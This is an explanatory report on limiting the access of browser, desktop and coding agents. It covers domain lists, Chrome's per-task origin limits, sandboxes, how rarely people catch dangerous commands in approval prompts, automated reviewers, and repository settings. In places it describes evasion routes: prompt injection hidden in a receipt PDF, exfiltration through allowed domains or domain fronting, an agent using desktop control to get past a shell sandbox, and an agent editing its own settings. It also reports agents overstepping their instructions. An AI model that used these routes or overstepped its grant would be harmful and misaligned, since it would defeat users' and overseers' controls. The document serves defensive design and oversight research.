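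Some products let an agent log in without seeing the password. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a setup in which the password manager 1Password fills in the login, so the password never reaches the model. A hijacked agent then can't reveal the password, but it is still logged in and can misuse the account.

Developers can also give up these divisions. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* explains how to attach a coding agent to a running copy of Chrome, which gives the agent access to all the data in the browser profile, including every open tab and all cookies. Google offers this because an agent in a separate browser often can't get past a company's login page. The developer has to enable remote debugging and click "Allow", but that one approval lets an agent brought in to fix one page also reach a bank tab, if one is open.

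### Lists of domains

A domain list restricts which sites an agent can reach, whoever is logged in. VS Code has a list of allowed domains and a list of denied ones. Both accept patterns, and the denied list takes precedence if they conflict. A company could allow `*.example.com` and deny `payroll.example.com`, so that the agent could reach every part of the company's site except payroll. Administrators can impose these lists on their staff.

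If hostile text tells the agent to send a file to the attacker's own site, an allowlist blocks the connection. It helps much less when the attacker can use an allowed site. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the manual for Claude Code's shell sandbox, warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data be stolen. An attacker can create an account there to receive the data. Allowed sites can also expose the agent to hostile text, since a webmail site displays messages from anyone who knows the email address.

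The filter may also fail to detect where a connection goes. The sandbox's built-in filter checks the site name a program gives when it connects, but doesn't decrypt the traffic. With a technique called domain fronting, a program can give the name of an allowed site and put the name of a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same delivery network, the request may reach the second one. Where this risk matters, Anthropic recommends a filter that decrypts and inspects traffic.

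A list may also cover only one of the ways an agent can reach the web. In Cowork, the network limits don't apply to the Chrome extension, other connectors, or the tools for searching the web and fetching pages. If a user blocks a site in the network settings, the agent may still be able to open it in Chrome.

### Chrome's limits for each task

A fixed list has to include every site that the agent might need for any task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design from Google's browser security team in which the list changes with the task. The design builds on the *origin*, the combination of protocol, host name and port that a browser uses to tell sites apart. Browsers normally stop a page from one origin from reading another origin's data. An agent can defeat this protection by reading one site and typing what it read into another.

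In Google's design, a *gating function* decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It never sees the content of web pages, so hostile text on a page can't influence it directly. It sorts the relevant origins into two sets:

- *Read-only origins*, whose content the agent can read.
- *Read-writable origins*, where the agent can also click and type.

Chrome doesn't send the model any content from other origins, even within a page, so the model doesn't receive an advertisement embedded from an unrelated site. The agent can carry data only to the read-writable origins. Before the agent can visit a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant. A fixed rule also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because the agent could otherwise hide private data in an address. This closes the kind of gap that links leave in desktop control.

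Chrome combines these limits with user confirmations. The user must confirm before the agent opens a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank or medical service, and before it logs in with Google's password manager. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, but it has to recognise the action to do so.

Parker writes that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set. That version therefore couldn't let an agent read a site without also letting it click there. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, repeats that Chrome limits agents to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention the two sets. The design is a good argument for dividing access by task, but it isn't evidence of how well Chrome does so, because neither article gives an attack success rate.

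### Separate profiles, accounts and machines

The easiest way to separate an agent from the user's accounts is a second browser profile, which has its own cookies and saved passwords. Anthropic recommends using a profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. An agent working in that profile can't use logins that exist only in the main one. The separation is weaker when the agent controls the desktop, because the user approves Chrome as a whole rather than a single profile. A second profile also doesn't protect files elsewhere on the computer.

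A separate operating-system account can protect those files. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that agents generally inherit all their user's rights, which people seldom give even to those they trust. The essay proposes giving an agent its own account and a home folder to work in. The user would list any other files, commands and network destinations it needs. Existing Unix and Linux permissions can enforce most of this.

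Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a similar Windows feature, in preview, that gives an agent its own standard account, without administrator rights. The agent works in a separate Windows session, so it can use applications while the user does other work. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes this setup as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

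How much a separate account protects depends on what it can open from the start. Under an early version of Microsoft's instructions, preserved in the forum guide *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, agents that needed the user's files got read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. Many people keep nearly all their files in those folders. Microsoft has since revised its documentation. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* reports that agents have no access to the folders by default, and that the user can allow it once, allow it always or refuse. The early instructions also let agents use any application installed for all users and any folder open to all accounts, so a shared family folder, for example, would stay exposed.

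Of the options in Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system, provides the strongest separation. An agent using the virtual machine's screen can click only on the applications inside it. But if the agent has network access, it can still leak anything it can read, and it can damage any folder that the user shares with write access. Anthropic also notes that isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to the model.

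### Why a shell sandbox doesn't contain desktop control

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, not the whole computer. When the agent runs a command in the sandbox, the operating system restricts that command and every program it starts. By default, these programs can write only to the current project folder, and the user has to approve each new network domain.

Desktop control sends clicks and keystrokes to ordinary applications, which run outside the sandbox with the user's normal rights. Suppose the operating system blocks a sandboxed command from saving a file in the user's Documents folder. If the user has approved a text editor for desktop control, the agent can still open the editor and use "Save As" to put the same file there, because the sandbox doesn't apply to the editor. A boundary that contains desktop control has to enclose the applications as well as the agent, as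 a virtual machine with its own desktop does.

The sandbox's default settings also leave gaps for shell commands. A sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords for cloud services. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.

Other products with a "sandbox" may set different limits. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states that Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, whereas Claude Code's allows no domain in advance. Microsoft also warns that a *worktree*, a separate copy of a project's files, is not a security boundary. A worktree keeps two agents from overwriting each other's work but doesn't limit what either can reach on the machine.

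### Filing an expense report

Google's *The new era of browsing* lists expense reports among the jobs testers gave to auto browse, the agent in Chrome. Suppose an employee has a hotel receipt attached to an email as a PDF and wants an agent to file it on the company's expense website. The agent has to find the email, read the date and amount, fill in the form, attach the PDF and submit the claim.

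The table compares three grants under the rules of Anthropic's products. The fresh browser is the one built into the Claude application, and the logged-in browser is Chrome with the extension. In the full-desktop case, the employee uses desktop control alone and approves the mail program, Finder and Chrome.

| Grant | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
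| Fresh browser | Public pages, including the expense site's login page | Only what a visitor without an account can change | The whole task, because it can't open the email or the form |
| Logged-in browser | The mailbox, the expense site and any other logged-in site that it has permission to use | Emails, expense claims and data on those other sites | Nothing in principle, but it has to ask before downloading the PDF or entering details such as a bank account |
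| Full desktop | Everything in the mail program, files that Finder can open and whatever Chrome displays | Emails and files | The web form, because desktop control can only view browsers |

With desktop control, the broadest grant, the agent can find the email and save the PDF, but it can't finish the job because it can't type into the expense site. It could finish if the company used a native expense program. If the employee adds the Chrome extension so the agent can fill in the web form, the agent has the exposure of both grants.

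The logged-in browser can do the whole task, but it also meets both of Anthropic's conditions for an injection attack, because the receipt comes from outside and the agent can send email as the employee. An attacker might hide instructions in the PDF to search the mailbox for confidential messages and forward them. Anthropic advises against using the extension for work accounts that contain sensitive company data, which would rule out many employees' mailboxes.

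Chrome's task limits would reduce this risk without removing it. The mail and expense sites are relevant to the task and the employee's bank isn't, so the hidden text couldn't send the agent to the bank. But it could still make the agent forward an email, because the agent has permission to work within the mail site. Only the automated checks or the confirmation before sending a message could stop that. Making the mail site read-only would prevent forwarding, but the agent could no longer click through the mailbox to find the receipt, so the employee would have to open the right message first.

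Another option is to split the work. The employee saves the PDF, gives it to the agent and logs in to the expense site in the fresh browser. The agent can then read only that receipt and the expense site. Hidden text in the receipt might still lead the agent to falsify the claim or misuse earlier claims, but the agent couldn't reach the mailbox. The drawback is that the employee has to download the receipt and log in by hand, and perhaps attach the file as well.

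Even this arrangement can expose more than the employee intends. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens several services. If the employee logs in to the expense site with a Google account that also opens the company's mail, the fresh browser may be logged in to both. The mailbox's only protection is then the separate approval the agent needs before it acts on the mail site.

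## Do approvals catch dangerous actions?

In the expense example, the mailbox's last protection was an approval. This is common, because limits on access must still let an agent do its job, and it can do harm with the access it has left. An approval helps only if the reviewer recognises a dangerous action and refuses it. The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automated, blocks.

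### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest measurement of how often people catch dangerous actions comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

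The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
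|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a rejection from either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943. Adding the human to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The gain is small partly because testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed. If their misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of 6.

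Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline suggests *prompt fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. The evidence would be weaker if the testers who saw many prompts differed from the rest, for example by approving everything quickly.

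Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might have helped a little, but there is no evidence in these figures that they would have brought testers close to auto mode's catch rate.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and its choice of commands and testers could have favoured that product. Chance is a much smaller concern, because with 1,053 sessions the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human catch rate is about 12 to 16 per cent.

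The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that a destructive command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The study can't separate these effects, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

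A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100 per cent but be useless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering article, reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. That test used an earlier version of the reviewer and different actions, but the low rate makes it unlikely that the reviewer reached its 89 per cent catch rate by blocking indiscriminately.

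The result is harder to apply to browser and desktop control because the testers judged commands. Someone who can read a command can tell what the computer will do, but a user asked to approve a click at the point (340, 200) would learn almost nothing from the request without seeing the screen. Desktop control mostly avoids this problem by asking for approval of a whole application, so the user has no individual clicks to judge. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would review an agent's clicks, or how wisely they approve applications.

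Willison, an outside commentator, agreed with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

### What people do with prompts at work

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people click through permission prompts by reflex and read plans more closely.

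By itself, the 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive person would approve too. The automated reviewer in Codex, which can't get bored, approves an even higher share of the requests it receives. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report a rate of about 99 per cent for use inside OpenAI, where they work.

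People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In Claude Code, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", and then tell Claude what to change. Someone who prefers a different database would choose that option. The 39 per cent still shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent when a question concerns work they care about.

Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people turning prompts off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 per cent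 are shares of all users or of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks turned off, without asking for approval. These users work at an AI company, so they probably didn't choose these settings mainly because they were unaware of the risk.

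The number of prompts is a more likely reason that approvals fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. The two groups overlap slightly. Because the collection has no count of sessions that went well, it can't show how risky bypass mode is, but it does connect running actions without prompts to actual problems.

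OpenAI's figures suggest that few prompts need to be rejected. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions. The sandbox permits 9,280, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The automated reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects 7, so a person answering the prompts would have seen about 100 acceptable requests for each one the reviewer stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, people's catch rate had already dropped to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. The figures come from different products and can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that a dangerous request often arrives long after the user has stopped reading the prompts.

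### Harm in real sessions

Unlike the experiment, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions covers real work. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic had a model score each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, but manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

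Flagging could have produced such a gap even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm, so the underlying risk is one in 1,000 in both. Suppose also that the safety systems flag all 10 harmful sessions in each mode. If they also flag 149 harmless sessions with manual approval, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 10 in 159, or 6.3 per cent. If they flag 407 harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate is 10 in 417, or 2.4 per cent. Flagging could also have hidden part of a real difference. We can't tell from the published rates how the modes compare in safety without knowing how many sessions each had and how many of those were flagged.

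Some users may also have kept manual approval because they worked on production systems, where a mistake counts as more severe on Anthropic's scale. The grading is also uncertain because a model had to judge from the session record whether the user had asked for the harmful action.

Manual mode doesn't mean that a person saw every action, either. Many users allow broad groups of commands, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from actions that never produced a prompt. The comparison therefore tests manual mode as people have set it up, which is relevant to choosing a default but is weaker evidence about human judgement. The comparison and the experiment have different weaknesses but similar results, so auto mode probably stops more harm than typical manual approval. We don't know how much more it stops in ordinary work.

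### Why careful people also miss problems

The problem with permission prompts predates AI agents. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that most people paid little attention to the permissions an application requested at installation, and that few understood them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, concludes from the wider research that showing people a request doesn't ensure they understand it, and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

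Even an attentive user can't tell from some approval prompts whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code. A developer would have to read the file before answering, perhaps dozens of times a day.

Even people who look for evidence may look for the wrong kind. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

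Studies of agents that operate a screen have found similar problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to step in during a run didn't improve to the same degree. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

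People supervising a screen agent can miss both manipulative designs and the agent's own actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), human supervision helped against *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate a user into a choice such as accepting hidden terms. It helped mainly because people were cautious, and they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. But they also focused so narrowly on the agent that they became less aware of the manipulative designs. The interface showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly.

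Better displays may not be enough to solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with a new interface and felt more confident, but as with the coding agents, greater confidence didn't come with meaningfully better accuracy.

These studies support the general finding that people are unreliable reviewers of an agent's individual actions, and they extend it to the browser, where Anthropic's study had no evidence. They don't confirm the 13.6 per cent figure, because none of them repeats Anthropic's experiment.

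Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) help explain why people accept this. Several practitioners skipped the agent's explanations because these were too long or took too much attention. One said that following the agent closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Part of the time an agent saves is time its user no longer spends checking.

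People can also supervise an agent without answering prompts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits or planned the work with the agent before it acted, monitored it during the run and reviewed the results afterwards. Both researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Users who catch few dangerous actions at approval prompts may therefore still have some control over the agent.

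### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer is a language model that only decides whether a proposed action should run. The reviewer isn't trying to finish the user's job, so it lacks the main agent's reason to get past obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI both run the reviewer in a separate model call so that it judges the action independently.

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies any rules that deny an action or require a person's approval for it. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without review, because these actions change nothing, and edit files inside the project, because developers can normally undo such edits with version control. Narrow rules that allow particular commands still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, which would let the most powerful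 commands skip review.

The remaining actions go through two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it lets an action through, the action runs. If not, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage corrects many false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the first had rightly stopped:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
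|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because the first stage alone would have interfered with about one ordinary action in 12. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, so a result of 17 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 30 per cent.

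**What the reviewer sees.** Claude's reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions that the agent has taken or proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, because the web pages and files in them could contain hostile instructions. This worked better in Anthropic's tests than giving the reviewer the full record, but it leaves the reviewer with less context. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

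Anthropic has since given the reviewer selected facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the reviewer now sees whether the project has any. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private.

The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for. In one example, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A reviewer given only the command could not have detected that the role was too powerful for the task.

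Judging consent is also the reviewer's main weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer may treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request doesn't clearly give.

Claude Code's reviewer has two kinds of blocking rule, which Anthropic calls soft and hard denials. A soft denial blocks destructive actions that a user might want, and a specific request can lift it. For example, the agent may overwrite a branch's history if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in hard denial blocks sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants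 to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Even a hard denial works only if the model recognises that the rule covers the action. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which Claude Code checks against the action before involving the model.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present. If the reviewer can't reach a verdict, for example because the check times out, Claude Code denies the action.

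Anthropic supplies the reviewer's fixed instructions and default rules. Users and employers can add their own rules in plain English, for instance to list the internal websites they trust. By default, the reviewer treats only the project folder and the code servers already linked to it as trusted. Claude Code ignores reviewer rules in repository settings, because a stranger could otherwise add exceptions through a project's settings. Users can also weaken the rules by accident. If they write a new list of hard denials and leave out the marker that keeps the defaults, they delete the built-in rule against leaking data.

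### Claude, Codex and VS Code compared

OpenAI and Microsoft implement the same basic idea differently. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer in Codex, although OpenAI has since released a newer version. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* covers Assisted permissions in VS Code, which users have to select because manual approval is the default.

| | Claude's auto mode | Codex Auto-review | VS Code Assisted permissions |
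|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing within the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval | Each tool call |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions | Microsoft doesn't specify |
| What happens after a refusal | The agent tries a safer way | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user | The user decides |
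| What happens after repeated refusals | Manual approval returns after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Nothing changes, because each refusal already goes to the user |
| Who writes the rules | Anthropic, with additions from users and employers | OpenAI, with changes by users and employers | Microsoft doesn't specify |

Codex's reviewer has more context than Claude's. It can see where the agent found a job number, and it occasionally looks up missing information itself. But it also reads the text that may have misled the agent, along with the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tried to avoid that weakness and accepted a reviewer with less context. No test compares the two designs with the same underlying model.

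The sandbox matters more in Codex, because actions that stay inside it receive no review. If users see too many requests, OpenAI advises them to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, and warns against broad exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

Codex users can pick a recent refusal from a list and approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes the approval into account but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, a user can state the request more specifically and let the agent try again, which works for soft denials but not for hard ones.

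The error rates in the companies' own tests are substantial. Auto mode missed 17 per cent of Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, and Codex's reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of OpenAI's synthetic cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode with an older model, reports a miss rate of 81 per cent. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so that figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

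These systems suit browser and desktop control less well than they suit shell commands. In Codex, the reviewer can approve the agent's first visit to a new website, but OpenAI leaves approval of desktop applications to the user. That is cautious, but people make this kind of decision poorly when they face many of them. There are far fewer applications than commands, so each request may get more attention.

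If Claude's reviewer doesn't see the results of earlier actions, it presumably doesn't see screenshots either. It would then know where the agent wanted to click, but not whether the button there was labeled "Save draft" or "Send". Anthropic describes withholding these results only for reviews that Claude Code itself requests, so the checks that run on Anthropic's servers may work differently. Auto mode did well on the browser tasks in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but the models had resisted nearly every attack on those tasks without it.

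### Combining a person with a reviewer

How a person's review and a model's are combined affects how much they catch. Anthropic's table implies that if either could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053. If the model instead forwarded the commands it distrusted to a person for the final decision, and people decided as the testers did, they would stop only the 137 that both had blocked and approve the other 800 the model had forwarded.

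VS Code's Assisted permissions follow the second arrangement. They would probably do better than this calculation suggests, because users would see fewer prompts and, unlike the testers, would know that a model had declined to approve each one. But fewer prompts alone may not help much, since the testers blocked only about 17 per cent even early in a session. Microsoft publishes no catch rate for the feature, so it is unclear how much knowing about the model's decision helps.

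Anthropic and OpenAI send a refusal back to the agent first, so most decisions never reach tired users. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that, because a person's attention is limited, a system that sends people too many decisions can become less safe than one that sends fewer.

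Claude Code users can still write a rule that always requires a person's approval for a certain command, even in auto mode. For example, a developer might require approval before the agent publishes code to a shared server. The rule matches the beginning of the command, so it misses the same action written another way. Anthropic suggests a more thorough check for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

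It also makes sense to have a person approve or reject the agent's plan. The user reads one plan instead of hundreds of commands, and can object to the whole approach before the agent has changed anything. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies. Approving a plan protects the user less if the agent later departs from it, or if a web page contains something the plan didn't cover. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and have auto mode review the actions that follow.

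Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems rather than leave them to the reviewer, and its engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This advice can be consistent with a human catch rate of 13.6 per cent, because someone making one important change can give it far more attention than a tester working through a long series of prompts. But the advice assumes that users know which action is important, and people in the browser studies often failed to recognise it.

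## Should a repository be able to widen what an agent may do?

If the settings let an agent take an action without review, neither a person nor an automated reviewer can stop it, and some of those settings can come from the repository. A team that uses Claude Code or Codex can keep a settings file in its repository so that everyone has the same configuration, and this file normally overrides each person's own preferences. But people also copy repositories from strangers, perhaps to try a tool or check a proposed change, and the software can't distinguish a stranger's settings file from a colleague's.

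### Which file takes priority

When several files contain the same setting, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level in this order, according to Anthropic:

1. Managed settings
2. Settings typed on the command line, which last for one session
3. The user's personal file for this project
4. Repository settings
5. User settings, which cover all of that person's projects

In a harmless example from Anthropic, a user turns off the tips that appear while Claude works, but the team's file turns them on, so the user sees tips only in that project. The user can turn them off again with a personal file for the project, which ranks above the team's. The same order is more worrying for permissions. Someone who wants to approve every command could open a copied repository whose file sets a looser mode, and might not notice the change.

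Lists work differently. If two files each list commands that can run without approval, Claude Code combines the lists, and neither file can remove the other's entries.

Codex ranks its settings in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, command-line options take priority, followed by the repository's settings, the user's, and the machine's. If a repository contains several settings files, the one closest to the user's current folder takes priority, so a subfolder's settings can override the project's. Codex skips the repository's settings files if the user hasn't trusted the project.

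In VS Code, workspace settings also usually override user settings, but some agent approvals are an exception. VS Code syncs a Copilot agent's saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses with the user settings. It doesn't copy workspace settings to the local program that runs the agent, so a repository's lists of commands that are approved or that always need approval have no effect there. An older way of running agents in VS Code still supports approvals for a single workspace, but Microsoft will remove it in February 2027.

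### What teams gain

One benefit of repository settings is that an agent behaves the same way on every machine. If the team's file allows the test command, the agent can run the tests without stopping to ask for approval, no matter who started it.

This matters most for cloud sessions, in which Claude Code works on a fresh copy of the repository on another machine. The user settings and the personal project file stay on the user's computer. A session on a single repository usually reads the repository's file, so a rule the team has committed still applies. A user who has denied an action only in their own settings loses that protection in the cloud.

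A team can also share restrictions. For example, developers often keep passwords and access keys in files named `.env`, and one shared rule can stop the agent's file tools from opening those files on everyone's machine. A new colleague gets this protection even without knowing the rule exists.

The protection depends on where the user starts the session, though. Claude Code reads the shared file from that folder and doesn't look for one in the folders above, so someone who starts in a subfolder misses the restrictions in the repository's main folder.

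The third benefit is easier onboarding. The shared file can include plugins and *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before each action. A new developer can copy the repository and have a working setup within minutes.

None of this requires broad permissions. Running tests requires permission for only a handful of commands, and sharing a restriction requires no permissions at all. It is hard to think of a project that would have to give an agent unrestricted permissions to get the same test results on every machine.

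### What can go wrong

The clearest objection is that the repository's author would be consenting on the user's behalf. If an agent deletes files or misuses an account, the user bears the loss, and the author may never hear of it.

This can happen among colleagues too. When a user of Claude Code's VS Code extension saves an approval, the prompt lets them choose which file to save it in, including the project's shared file. If they choose the shared file and commit it, the approval applies to the whole team, even if it was hasty. The terminal version avoids this by saving such approvals only in the user's personal file for the project.

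A second problem is that permissions can change without anyone noticing. A careful user may read the settings file after first copying a repository, but later versions arrive in updates with many other changes. Anthropic says that Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including those to permissions and hooks, without a restart. A developer who downloads colleagues' latest work during a session may therefore continue the session under different rules.

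The agent may also be able to edit the repository's settings file, which sits in the project folder, where an agent normally has permission to make changes. If a hostile web page led the agent to add a rule allowing some command, the agent could run that command later in the same session.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safeguards against an agent changing its own settings. Claude Code applies extra checks before the agent writes to its settings folder, although bypass mode skips the prompts. Users can also turn on a setting that stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the project. It also stops them from editing Claude Code's settings files inside the project, because such an edit could lift the block. Anthropic notes that the setting doesn't limit shell commands, which need a sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox that lets an agent write to the project keeps the `.codex` settings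 folder read-only in some environments, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

Many people open a repository only to read it, or to ask an agent what it does. If its settings file took effect as soon as they opened it, they would be exposed without having run anything. A stranger's code could do far more damage than a settings file, but anyone who runs that code on their own account has already given it access to their files. Coding agents have had vulnerabilities that gave a project's files more power than the user had agreed to, which is one reason to keep these programs up to date.

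### Tighten but don't loosen

Claude Code increasingly lets a repository add restrictions on the agent but not remove the user's own. Anthropic states this most plainly for the setting that stops file tools from reading outside the project: "a repository can turn the block on for itself but can't lift yours". If the user's and the repository's settings files disagree about this block, the stricter value applies, whichever file ranks higher.

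Anthropic applies the rule separately to each setting:

| Setting in the repository's file | Effect on the agent | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|---|
| Start in auto mode or bypass mode | More freedom | Ignores it |
| Start in a mode that accepts file edits | More freedom | Applies it |
| Allow certain actions without approval | More freedom | Waits for workspace trust |
| Open folders outside the project | More freedom | Waits for workspace trust |
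| Skip the warning before bypass mode | More freedom | Ignores it |
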